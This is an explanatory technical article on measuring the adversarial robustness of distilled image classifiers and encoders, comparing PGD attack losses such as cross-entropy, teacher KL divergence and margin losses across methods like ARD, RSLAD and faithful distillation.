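# Choosing attack losses to evaluate the adversarial robustness of distilled models

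## What is being attacked: distilled students and the losses they are trained with

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Engineers use it when the larger network is too slow or too big for the device that has to run it, such as a phone. In one pairing from *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019), the student had about 5% as many parameters as the teacher and needed about 1.4% as much arithmetic to classify an image.

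Image classifiers of any size make mistakes on inputs that an adversary has altered very slightly, and small classifiers are harder to protect than large ones. Adversarial distillation tries to transfer a teacher's robustness to a student. To test how well this worked, researchers attack the student and count the answers it still gets right. The attack is an optimisation that changes the input step by step to increase a quantity called the attack loss. Evaluators can choose from several attack losses, and the robustness they measure depends on that choice.

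### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for a small change to an ordinary input that makes the classifier get it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), caps the size of the change. Most work on distilled image classifiers sets ε to 8/255 per pixel value. Colour values in an ordinary image file are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each one by at most 8.

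Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Ideally, one would measure the share of inputs for which no change within the budget causes an error, which is a stricter standard, but there are too many possible changes to try them all. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Even counting only whole-number changes, the budget allows up to 17 to the power 3,072 variants, a number with about 3,780 digits.

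An attack searches only a tiny part of that space. Finding an error shows that the model is not robust on that input, but an error may still exist if the attack finds none. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better search can lower this bound but not raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) also noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case.

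The bound can be very loose. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes a student that classified 83.13% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With the same perturbation budget for every attack, the student's accuracy was 64.11% under a one-step attack and 51.36% under a 20-step attack on the same kind of loss. It was 50.37% under an attack on the gap between class scores and 48.05% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks.

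### Projected gradient descent

The 20-step attack in that list is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ)) ]

- xₜ is the altered image after t steps. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget.
- L is the attack loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image: for each pixel value, how fast L rises as that value rises. Training uses gradients to change the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image moves.
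- The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount η, the step size. The budget caps each pixel value separately, so if the loss were a straight slope nearby, this would be the best possible use of a small step.
- Π is the projection. It pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. Implementations also keep values within the range of a valid image.

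Goldblum and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 during training. Without the projection, a pixel value could change by 20/255, well over the 8/255 allowed. The attack increases the loss, but it is called projected gradient descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. The one-step attack in Zhu and colleagues' results, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

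The update does not specify the loss L. Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy against the true label, and they had a good argument that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. But that experiment measured how high PGD could push cross-entropy on networks trained without a teacher. It doesn't show whether optimizing some other quantity would find errors that cross-entropy misses.

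### From class scores to losses

The candidates for L all start from the network's logits, the raw scores it gives each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, an invented classifier might have three classes, cat, dog and frog, and be given a photograph of a cat.

| Network and image | Logits (cat, dog, frog) | Probabilities |
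|---|---|---|
| Student, original image | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Student, perturbed image | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |
| Teacher, original image | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Teacher, perturbed image | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

The perturbation has fooled the student, which now favours "dog". The teacher has lost some confidence but still gives the right answer.

Label cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gives the true class, and it is computed without the teacher's output. It is 0.41 on the original image (−ln 0.67) and 1.41 on the perturbed one.

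Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum over classes of P · ln(P / Q).

KL divergence is zero when the two outputs agree exactly and positive otherwise. Two versions matter for distilled students. Clean-teacher divergence compares the student's output on the perturbed image with the teacher's output on the original, and in the example KL(teacher ‖ student) is 0.81. Same-input divergence compares both networks' outputs on the perturbed image. It is only 0.42 here because the teacher's output has also shifted somewhat towards "dog".

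KL divergence is not symmetric. With the student's distribution in the first place, the clean-teacher figure is 0.94 instead of 0.81.

Temperature is a number τ that divides the logits before softmax. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities. At τ = 2, the student's output on the original image becomes 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At τ = 30, the value Goldblum and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, all three probabilities are within about one percentage point of 1/3.

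### Ordinary distillation

In ordinary distillation the student sees unaltered images and adjusts its weights to reduce

w · τ² · (KL divergence between student and teacher) + (1 − w) · (label cross-entropy).

The weight w sets how much the teacher counts relative to the true labels. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradient caused by dividing the logits by τ. The teacher's probabilities, known as soft labels, carry more information than a class name alone, so a cat that looks somewhat like a dog gets a different target from one that doesn't.

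How much robustness a student inherits from its teacher depends heavily on the setup. Goldblum and colleagues first distilled a non-robust teacher, and the resulting students had 0.0% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. They then distilled a teacher with 44.46% robust accuracy that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed inputs. A much smaller student reached 38.21%, though it was trained only on unperturbed images. A larger teacher with slightly higher robust accuracy, 45.75%, produced a student with 5.46%.

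Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, concluded that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness, and reported a student with 5.97% robust accuracy. This conflicts less with Goldblum and colleagues' results than it appears to, because Shao and colleagues gave the true labels half the weight. When Goldblum and colleagues varied w with their more successful teacher, the student's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% at w = 1 to 28.36% at w = 0.99, and to 2.73% at w = 0.5.

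### Adversarial distillation as a two-level problem

Adversarial distillation adds an attack to every training step. There are two levels:

1. Inner step: hold the student's weights fixed and search within the budget around the image x for a perturbed image x′ that makes some loss large. This search is the training attack, and it is nearly always PGD with about ten steps.
2. Outer step: hold x′ fixed and update the student's weights to bring its output on x′ closer to a target that comes from the teacher.

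The two-loss structure comes from adversarial training, where Mądry and colleagues use label cross-entropy both to generate adversarial examples and to train the model on them. Distillation allows more combinations because either loss can also use the teacher's outputs, and four methods cover the main ones.

Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), from Goldblum and colleagues, keeps the usual attack on label cross-entropy but trains the student to match, on the adversarial example x′, the teacher's output on the clean input x. Under 20-step PGD, the small student reached 50.22% accuracy, compared with 44.46% for its teacher and 46.90% for the same small network adversarially trained without a teacher.

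IAD (Introspective Adversarial Distillation), from Zhu and colleagues, also leaves the attack unchanged. They observed that in ARD-style training, the teacher misclassifies more and more of the student's perturbed images as the student improves. IAD therefore adds a second target, the student's own output on the original image. The weight on this target is 1 − p^0.1, where p is the probability that the teacher gives the true class on x′. This weight grows slowly as p falls, from about 0.07 at p = 0.5 to 0.37 at p = 0.01.

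*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced RSLAD (Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation), which uses the teacher in the attack and removes the true labels from training. The attack maximizes the divergence between the student's output on the perturbed input and the teacher's output on the clean input. The outer step then trains the student with the teacher's clean outputs as its only targets. The RSLAD student scored 51.49% under AutoAttack, against 49.19% for ARD with the same teacher. RSLAD also changed the outer loss and trained for 300 epochs, compared with 200 in ARD's original recipe, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the new attack alone.

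Huang, Chen and colleagues introduced AdaAD (Adaptive Adversarial Distillation) in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*. They argued that a fixed target forces the student to give the same output everywhere around x, which over-smooths it and reduces accuracy. Their attack maximizes same-input divergence by searching for the point where student and teacher disagree most, and the outer step reduces the disagreement there. The gradient has to pass through both networks, whereas RSLAD runs the teacher once per image and treats the result as a constant. In the pairing that Goldblum and colleagues measured, one pass through the teacher takes about 70 times as much computation as one through the student, so the teacher would account for nearly all of such an attack's computation.

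| Method | Loss that the training attack climbs | Outputs compared | Target for the student on x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Label cross-entropy | Student on x′, true label | Teacher's output on x |
| IAD | Label cross-entropy | Student on x′, true label | Teacher's output, plus the student's own output on x |
| RSLAD | Clean-teacher divergence | Student on x′, teacher on x | Teacher's output on x |
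| AdaAD | Same-input divergence | Student on x′, teacher on x′ | Teacher's output on x′ |

Researchers still disagree about how the teacher should shape the inner step. *MMARD* (2025) criticises ARD and IAD for not using the teacher in that step, and RSLAD for using it only on clean images, where a robust teacher's predictions lie far from its decision boundary. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that stronger teachers do not always produce more robust students. It attributes much of this to how often the student's adversarial examples also fool the teacher, and it reweights the training examples accordingly.

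### Printed losses and coded losses

The order of the arguments in KL is easy to get backwards, so anyone reusing one of these losses in an attack should read the code as well as the paper. Huang and colleagues write KL(S ‖ T), with the student first. Zi and colleagues also put the student first, but they separate the arguments with a comma, which doesn't specify the direction.

PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, the function usually used, takes its arguments in the opposite order from the mathematical notation, as its documentation notes. It takes the model's output first and the target second, and computes KL(target ‖ output). Code that passes the student first and the teacher second therefore computes KL(teacher ‖ student), the reverse of how a reader would interpret Huang and colleagues' formula.

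Released code for TRADES, a related form of adversarial training in which the network serves as its own teacher, shows the effect. Zi and colleagues list the TRADES training attack as KL(f(x′), f(x)), with the perturbed output first. The TRADES-style attack in the Torchattacks library passes the outputs in the same order, with the clean output as the target, but it maximizes KL(clean ‖ perturbed).

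The two directions of KL divergence give similar values in the cat example, 0.81 and 0.94, but they behave differently at the extremes. With the teacher's clean output fixed, KL(teacher ‖ student) grows without limit as the student's probability for "cat" goes to zero. KL(student ‖ teacher) can't exceed 3.17 in the example, which it reaches when the student puts all its probability on "frog", the class to which the teacher gives the lowest probability. An attack can therefore end at a different perturbed input depending on which direction it uses.

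Another easy mistake is to use PyTorch's default setting for KL divergence, which averages over classes as well as images and so doesn't give the true value. In the notes to their released code, Zi and colleagues say that this makes the divergence ten times smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, and they multiply by ten to compensate. The factor affects the weight update but should make no difference to a PGD step, which keeps only the sign of the gradient.

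Papers can also be inconsistent about temperature. The equation for ARD applies it inside the training attack, but the step-by-step algorithm in the same paper omits it, which makes the two losses quite different at τ = 30.

### Which loss should the evaluator use?

Once the student is trained, the evaluator must choose an attack loss, which need not be the one used in training. One reason to reuse the training loss is that the method was designed around it. For RSLAD and AdaAD, another reason is that the loss depends on the teacher, whose behaviour the student is meant to have learned.

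One argument against attacking with the distillation loss is that the student has been trained for hundreds of epochs to make this loss hard to raise, so the attack may target the student where it is most robust. A teacher-based loss is also less closely tied to classification error. Huang and colleagues note that the points AdaAD finds are not necessarily adversarial, which they consider an advantage for training. In an evaluation it would be a defect, because a large disagreement with the teacher does not lower the student's robust accuracy if the student's answer is still correct.

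Researchers have mostly not attacked distilled students with the losses used to train them. Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD on clean-teacher divergence, then tested it with five attacks, none of which uses the teacher. The choice of attack still matters, because attacks that ignore the teacher can rank models differently. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a network trained with TRADES beat an IAD student by 0.84 points under 20-step PGD and by 0.81 under AutoAttack, but lost to it by 0.45 under the attack on class-score gaps. These margins are small, but papers in this area often claim progress on margins no larger.

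## Decide what to measure: wrong answers or disagreement with the teacher

An attack on a distilled student can search for a perturbed image that the student gets wrong, or for one on which the student and teacher disagree. Robust accuracy counts wrong answers, while teacher-based losses come closer to measuring disagreement. The two counts can differ a lot, so it makes sense to decide which one matters before choosing an attack loss.

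### Where errors and disagreements part

For any one perturbed image x′ there are four possibilities:

| | Teacher right on x′ | Teacher wrong on x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Student right on x′ | No error, no disagreement | Disagreement, but no student error |
| Student wrong on x′ | Student error and disagreement | Student error; disagreement only if they choose different wrong classes |

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the student labels correctly, whatever the teacher answers. A count of disagreements ignores the true label, so it penalizes a student for being right when the teacher is wrong, and it misses every error where both networks give the same wrong answer. In the cat example, only the student switched to "dog". If the teacher had switched too, the two would have agreed, and the student's error would not have been counted.

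The difference between the two counts depends on how robust the teacher is. If no perturbation within the budget fools the teacher on a given image, the student disagrees with the teacher exactly when it is wrong, so the counts match. Real teachers can be fooled on some images, so the counts can differ.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* measured how often perturbations made against a student also move its teacher. A perturbation counts if the teacher's output on it is at least as close to the teacher's output under an attack on the teacher itself as to the teacher's clean output. Across four robust teachers, the share ranged from 0.15, where the student kept 41.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, to 0.98, where the student kept 52.21%. These shares can't fill in the table above because a teacher's output can shift a long way without its answer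 becoming wrong.

When a large model is used to check a small one, the most worrying inputs are those that fool only the small one. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) describes an attack that targets the difference between image classifiers and their compressed versions, which were either quantised (weights stored less precisely) or pruned (some weights removed). The attack was only 1.7–3.6% worse than PGD at fooling the compressed model, and 1.9–4.2 times more likely to escape detection by the original model, which usually still gave the right answer.

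### Disagreement examples and faithful imitators

*Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest treatment of disagreement in distillation. It defines an adversarial disagreement example as an image x on which student and teacher choose the same class, although they choose different classes on some x′ within the budget. This definition does not use the true label. Distillation agreement is the share of test images x on which the two networks agree and for which no such x′ exists.

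Two networks can also choose the same class with very different confidence, which matters if another system acts on the probabilities. For this case Lamb and colleagues define a faithful imitator. The definition allows any measure of distance, and they use the largest difference in probability for any one class. A student is then an (ε, δ)-faithful imitator of its teacher around x if

max over classes c of | p_teacher(c | x′) − p_student(c | x′) | ≤ δ, for every x′ within ε of x.

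A δ of 0 means identical outputs, and 1 is the largest possible gap. In the cat example, the gap is 0.18 on the original image and 0.42 on the perturbed one, so δ must be at least 0.42. The smallest δ that works, written δ*, equals the largest gap anywhere within the budget. For most networks, δ* is too hard to compute exactly, so Lamb and colleagues bound it from above and below.

The lower bound comes from running PGD with the confidence gap as the attack loss. PGD may miss the largest gap, so the result is only a lower bound.

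The upper bound comes from a calculation that covers every x′ in the budget at once:

1. Take the range of values that each pixel can have and work out, layer by layer, the range that each unit of the network can reach. Straight lines above and below each nonlinear activation function stand in for the function itself. This makes the problem solvable but adds some slack.
2. Turn the ranges of the logits z into bounds on the differences between them. The probability of class i is 1 / (1 + the sum over other classes j of exp(zⱼ − zᵢ)), so these differences give a highest and a lowest possible probability for each class.
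3. For each class, subtract the student's lowest probability from the teacher's highest, and the teacher's lowest from the student's highest. The largest result is the upper bound on δ*.

The last step bounds the two networks separately, so the teacher's highest probability and the student's lowest may come from different perturbed images. The bound is therefore usually above zero even when the student is an exact copy of the teacher.

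### What the CIFAR-10 results show

Lamb and colleagues trained four students from one robust teacher, using standard distillation, ARD, RSLAD and their own method, faithful distillation, whose training attack maximizes same-input divergence as AdaAD's does. The networks were very small by the standards of this field, and the teacher classified only 63.09% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a budget of 8/255 the results were:

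| Student | Agreement with teacher | Robust accuracy | Average confidence gap, PGD lower bound | Average confidence gap, verified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 42% | 36% | 0.388 | 0.983 |
| ARD | 61% | 53% | 0.317 | 0.910 |
| RSLAD | 62% | 48% | 0.291 | 0.873 |
| Faithful distillation | 71% | 56% | 0.245 | 0.864 |

Every student agreed with its teacher more often than it was right, presumably because shared mistakes count as agreement. The teacher's own robust accuracy was 58%. The order of ARD and RSLAD also depends on the measure, with ARD five points ahead on robust accuracy and one point behind on agreement.

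That reversal shows what can happen, but it is weak evidence about ARD and RSLAD because the figures seem to come from a small sample, perhaps 100 images, where one percentage point is one image. All the CIFAR-10 percentages for agreement and robust accuracy are whole numbers, and the teacher's accuracy without an attack is 72% in these results, well above its 63.09% on the test set.

The agreement figures are also upper bounds, and possibly loose ones. To find disagreements, Lamb and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD on the student's cross-entropy against the class the teacher had chosen. This attack pushes the student away from the teacher's answer but isn't designed to change the teacher's answer, so it can miss an x′ on which the teacher changes its answer and the student doesn't.

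Agreement can't replace robust accuracy either. If student and teacher agree throughout the budget on a share A of images, and the teacher is right throughout the budget on a share R, the student must be right on at least A + R − 1. For the faithful distillation student, this lower bound is 0.71 + 0.58 − 1, or 29%, far below the 56% measured directly. Even 29% isn't guaranteed, because the measured A and R may both be too high.

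The advantage of faithful distillation depends partly on how much weight its loss gives the teacher. On CIFAR-10, its student learned from the teacher alone, while ARD and RSLAD weighted two terms of their losses equally. When faithful distillation gave half the weight to the true labels, its verified upper bound rose from 0.864 to 0.907, above RSLAD's 0.873. Its PGD lower bound rose only to 0.265 and was still the lowest of the four.

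### Why PGD could not settle the order

Lamb and colleagues measured the confidence gap on each of three images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using different numbers of PGD steps. On all three, the ranking of the RSLAD and faithful distillation students changed with the number of steps. On one image, the RSLAD student looked more faithful by 0.059 after one step and less faithful by 0.0005 after 50. On another, the ranking changed twice.

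Most of these margins are tiny, so the flips mainly show that the two students were nearly tied. But on one image, an evaluator who stopped after one step would have reported a clear winner when there was none. The test-set averages also conflicted. At 8/255, the gaps found by PGD were smaller for RSLAD (0.081 against 0.089), while the verified upper bounds were smaller for faithful distillation (0.322 against 0.341).

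Lamb and colleagues concluded that PGD results alone cannot support such comparisons. They wanted verified bounds because these don't depend on the choice of attack and give users a guarantee. That guarantee covers how closely the student follows its teacher, whereas certified robust accuracy guarantees correct answers.

Guarantees for each student prove that one is more faithful than another only if its upper bound falls below the other's lower bound. Lamb and colleagues report average bounds for 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and none meets this condition. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the upper bounds are so close to 1, the largest possible gap, that they rule out very little. The method can prove a ranking on single images, though. On one CIFAR-10 image at 4/255, the faithful distillation student's gap was at most 0.375 and the standard student's was at least 0.433.

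### Students that output no labels

Some students, such as image encoders, don't predict classes. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other models use for tasks such as classification or depth estimation. The student learns to match the embeddings of a teacher encoder, so its robust accuracy is undefined until someone adds a task.

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, show how much that step matters. They used DeACL to train a robust student from an encoder that had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. DeACL keeps the student's clean embeddings close to the teacher's and its perturbed embeddings close to its own clean ones. They then froze the student, trained a linear classifier on top, and ran 20-step PGD at 8/255 with two losses. The embedding attack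 maximized the distance between the student's perturbed and clean embeddings, while the task attack maximized label cross-entropy through the classifier.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, embedding attack | Accuracy, cross-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL10 | 97% | 83% | 23% |

The CIFAR-10 student does worse than random guessing when the attack targets the answer, but it would look very robust if tested with only the embedding attack. The embedding attack also understated the damage on other tasks. When the student had to label every pixel of PASCAL VOC photographs, its score (the overlap between predicted and true regions) fell from 0.51 to 0.30 under the embedding attack and to 0.02 under an attack on pixel-wise cross-entropy. For depth estimation, the error rose from 0.68 to 0.92 under the embedding attack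 and to 1.71 under an attack on the depth loss.

The embedding attack is strong against undefended encoders. It cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94% to 1% on the undefended version of the same encoder. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for another undefended encoder. Embedding attacks cut its classification accuracy from 96.3% to between 0.1% and 7.9%, depending on which part of the embedding they targeted, and an attack on the classifier's output cut it to zero. The large difference between the two kinds of attack appears once training has made the embedding hard to move. The attacker can then do better with a small movement in the direction that changes the answer.

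DeACL students can be more robust than these. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) reports 48.85% accuracy under AutoAttack for a DeACL student on CIFAR-10, again with a linear classifier. Its encoders were trained on CIFAR-10 itself, and Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute their own low figures to the mismatch between ImageNet training and other test sets. Their STL10 result fits this explanation, since STL10 is a subset of ImageNet.

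A strong attack is still necessary after choosing the right quantity to measure. In the same comparison, the DeACL student was more accurate than the ProFeAT student under 20-step PGD (57.09% to 54.50%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (48.85% to 51.95%). Agreement with the teacher would have been a poor test for either student because their teachers were not trained for robustness, and a comparable teacher on CIFAR-100 had 0% robust accuracy. A student that imitated such a teacher under attack would not have been robust.

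Many recent encoder students are versions of CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same embedding space. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest. These similarities work as logits, so evaluators can use the usual classification losses without training a classifier. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained an encoder to keep its embedding of a perturbed image close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean one. Its classification tests used 100-step attacks on label cross-entropy and on a targeted version of the DLR loss, a normalised gap between class scores. With perturbations of up to 2/255, the most robust encoder averaged 45.9% accuracy over 13 datasets it had not been trained on, against 0.0% for the original CLIP.

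They also prove that two image embeddings a small distance apart must have similar class scores. A guaranteed upper limit on embedding distance could therefore keep attacks from changing the model's answers, but PGD can't provide one because it only finds a lower bound on the largest distance an attack can cause.

Cross-entropy and DLR are still used for this purpose. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) uses both to test robustness passed from one CLIP model to another, at a budget of 1/255. *MMT-ARD* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 4/255 for its distilled CLIP students but no attack loss, so a reader can't tell whether the attack targeted labels or embeddings.

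### Which quantity to use

An evaluation should measure wrong answers if those cause the harm, and disagreement with the teacher only if something in practice depends on the student matching it. Each quantity needs its own attack, because the perturbation that causes an error may not be the one that causes the most disagreement.

| Practical question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| How often can an attacker make the student answer wrongly? | Robust accuracy against the true labels |
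| Will checks against the teacher catch attacks on the student? | Share of images on which an attack makes the student wrong while the teacher stays right |
| Can the student replace the teacher without changing its answers? | Distillation agreement |
| Can a system that relies on the teacher's probabilities use the student's instead? | Largest confidence gap, with a verified upper bound where the networks are small enough |
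| Is an encoder robust enough for a given task? | Robust performance on that task, under an attack on the task's own loss |

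## What each attack loss rewards: teacher divergence, cross-entropy and margins

An evaluator who counts wrong answers needs an attack loss that is high where the student is wrong. An attack can miss an existing error because the search stops short of the loss's maximum, or because the maximum is at an input the student still gets right. More steps and restarts can fix only the first problem.

### The consistency test

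Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already survived attacks designed for them. They found that many of the original evaluations had used a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so an attack could fail even if it maximised the loss perfectly. They recommend consistent losses, for which a higher value means a more successful attack. If any input within the perturbation budget is misclassified, the input that maximises a consistent loss is misclassified too.

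The simplest consistent loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the student is wrong and 0 when it is right. PGD can't use it because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Every practical attack loss replaces it with a function that has a usable gradient, and some of these functions are much closer to the 0-1 loss than others. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a loss can have its maximum in the right place and still be hard to maximize.

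### What each loss pushes on

PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, then passes it back through the network to the pixels. The logit gradient therefore shows which logits the attack pushes up or down. Here, z denotes the student's logits on the perturbed image, s the resulting probabilities, and y the one-hot label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

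Label cross-entropy is −ln s for the true class. In terms of the logits, this is

−(true-class logit) + ln(sum over classes of exp(zⱼ)).

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to any logit zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is the probability sᵢ. The other term contributes −1 for the true class only, so the gradient is s − y.

For clean-teacher divergence, let q be the teacher's output on the original image, which stays fixed during the attack. KL(q ‖ s) is the sum of qᵢ ln qᵢ, which the attacker can't change, minus the sum of qᵢ ln sᵢ. Because the entries of q add up to 1, the part that can change equals

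−(sum of qᵢ zᵢ) + ln(sum of exp(zⱼ)),

and its gradient is s − q. The teacher's probabilities have simply taken the place of the label.

The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so its gradient is 1 for that wrong class, −1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The table gives all three gradients when the first class is correct, the teacher's clean output is q = (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), and the student's current output is s = (0.55, 0.41, 0.04).

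| Attack loss | Gradient for the logits | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Label cross-entropy | s − y | (−0.45, 0.41, 0.04) |
| Clean-teacher divergence | s − q | (0.05, −0.04, −0.01) |
| Margin loss | 1 for the highest wrong class, −1 for the true class | (−1, 1, 0) |

Attacks that maximize cross-entropy or the margin loss lower the true-class logit. The gradient of the teacher divergence raises it, because the student is already slightly more confident than its teacher and making it even more confident is the quickest way to increase the difference. Cross-entropy never raises this logit, because its gradient there is the true-class probability minus 1, which is never positive.

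The divergence gradient can also be split into two parts:

s − q = (s − y) + (y − q).

The first bracket is the cross-entropy gradient. The second is a constant term that pushes towards the correct class, and its size depends on how much probability the teacher gives to wrong classes. If the teacher is confident and correct, with q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the constant term is only (0.02, −0.01, −0.01). For a student whose output is (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.55, 0.50, 0.05) and the divergence gradient is (−0.53, 0.49, 0.04). On images like this, the two attacks are nearly the same after the early steps.

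The size of the cross-entropy gradient matters too when one perturbation has to change many predictions, as in an attack on a student that labels every pixel. The gradient is largest for pixels whose true class already has a low probability. *TsallisPGD* (2026) reports that these pixels therefore have too much influence on PGD's updates, which makes confidently classified pixels hard to change. An image with a single label doesn't have this problem, because PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient.

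### Why a divergence attack starts on flat ground

KL(q ‖ s) is at its minimum when the student matches the teacher exactly, and there both the loss and its gradient s − q are zero. Distillation trains the student to reach this match, so an attack that starts from the unperturbed image starts at or near the minimum. If the match is exact, the sign of every gradient entry is zero and PGD never moves.

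When a network acts as its own teacher, as in TRADES, the two outputs always match exactly before the input is perturbed, so the divergence has zero slope at that point. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), an earlier method that also penalises changes in a network's own output, instead approximates the divergence to second order and perturbs the input in the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most steeply.

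PGD needs a random start instead. In RSLAD training, Zi and colleagues start the attack from a random perturbation of size 0.001, about an eighth of its step size. This is enough to start the attack because the sign function turns even a tiny gradient into a full-sized step.

The random start can also determine which direction the attack takes. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) analyses a two-class logistic model and finds two peaks in the divergence, on opposite sides of the original input. The model's confidence in its answer falls at one peak and rises at the other. For small budgets, the heights of the peaks differ only by a term proportional to ε³.

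For example, suppose such a model gives the right class a probability of 0.70, and the attacker can shift the logit by 0.5 either way. Lowering the probability to 0.59 gives a divergence of 0.028, and raising it to 0.79 gives 0.024. The better attack, lowering the probability, gives the larger divergence, but PGD moves further in whichever direction its starting point has already shifted the probability. With starting points spread evenly around the input, about half the runs would make the model more confident in the right answer.

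A student and a separate teacher rarely match exactly, so the gradient at the original image is usually small but not zero. The mismatch sets the direction of the first step. If the student is more confident than the teacher, that step pushes the student towards the right answer, as in the table above.

### Where divergence ranks a failed attack above a success

Starting points would matter less if the highest divergence were always an error. It isn't, as the same teacher output shows. The teacher is right, but it barely prefers the first class to the second: q = (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). Suppose an attacker can reach any of three student outputs:

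| Student's output | Answer | Clean-teacher divergence | Label cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | Right | 1.46 | 0.02 | −4.58 | −1 |
| Fooled: (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | Wrong | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Spread out: (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Right | 0.20 | 0.92 | −0.29 | −1 |

The fooled student makes the error an attacker wants, but its divergence is almost zero because its output is so close to the teacher's. The confident student is right, yet its divergence is nearly 300 times higher. An attack that perfectly maximised clean-teacher divergence would therefore select the confident output and be recorded as a failure. Cross-entropy ranks the two outputs correctly, with 0.80 for the fooled student and 0.02 for the confident one.

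Pushing the student much further into the second class, to an output of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), scores 1.69, only a little above the 1.46 of the confident right answer. Scores are highest when the student is pushed into the class that the teacher considers least likely, with (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) scoring 3.52. Divergence therefore rewards the error that is probably hardest to cause the most and the easiest one the least.

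KL(q ‖ s) can be arbitrarily high without the student making an error. If the teacher gives a wrong class any probability, the student can increase the divergence without limit by moving its own probability for that class toward zero while its prediction stays correct.

Extra confidence raises the score much less when the teacher is already confident. With q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the fooled output in the table scores 0.71 and the confident one scores 0. To reach 0.71 by becoming more confidently right, the student would have to reduce the probability of each wrong class to about 10⁻¹⁸. The spread-out right answer scores 0.81, which is more than the fooled one, but cross-entropy has the same fault. Rewarding confident right answers is mainly a problem on images where the teacher splits its probability between classes. A small perturbation is probably also most likely to fool the student on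 these images, so an evaluation shouldn't miss them.

### Cross-entropy can fail too

The spread-out output in the table is correct, but its cross-entropy of 0.92 is higher than the fooled output's 0.80. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, while the student is wrong when another class has a higher probability. A student that spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes can give the true class only 0.40 and still predict it.

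Cross-entropy determines whether a student's answer is right only when it is low or high enough. A student that gives the true class more than half the probability must be right, so cross-entropy below ln 2, or 0.69, always means a right answer. With K classes, a student that gives the true class less than 1/K must be wrong, so cross-entropy above ln K always means an error. Between these thresholds, the answer can be right or wrong. This range runs from 0.69 to 1.10 with three classes, to 2.30 with ten and to 4.61 with a hundred. With two classes, the thresholds are equal, so cross-entropy separates right answers from errors.

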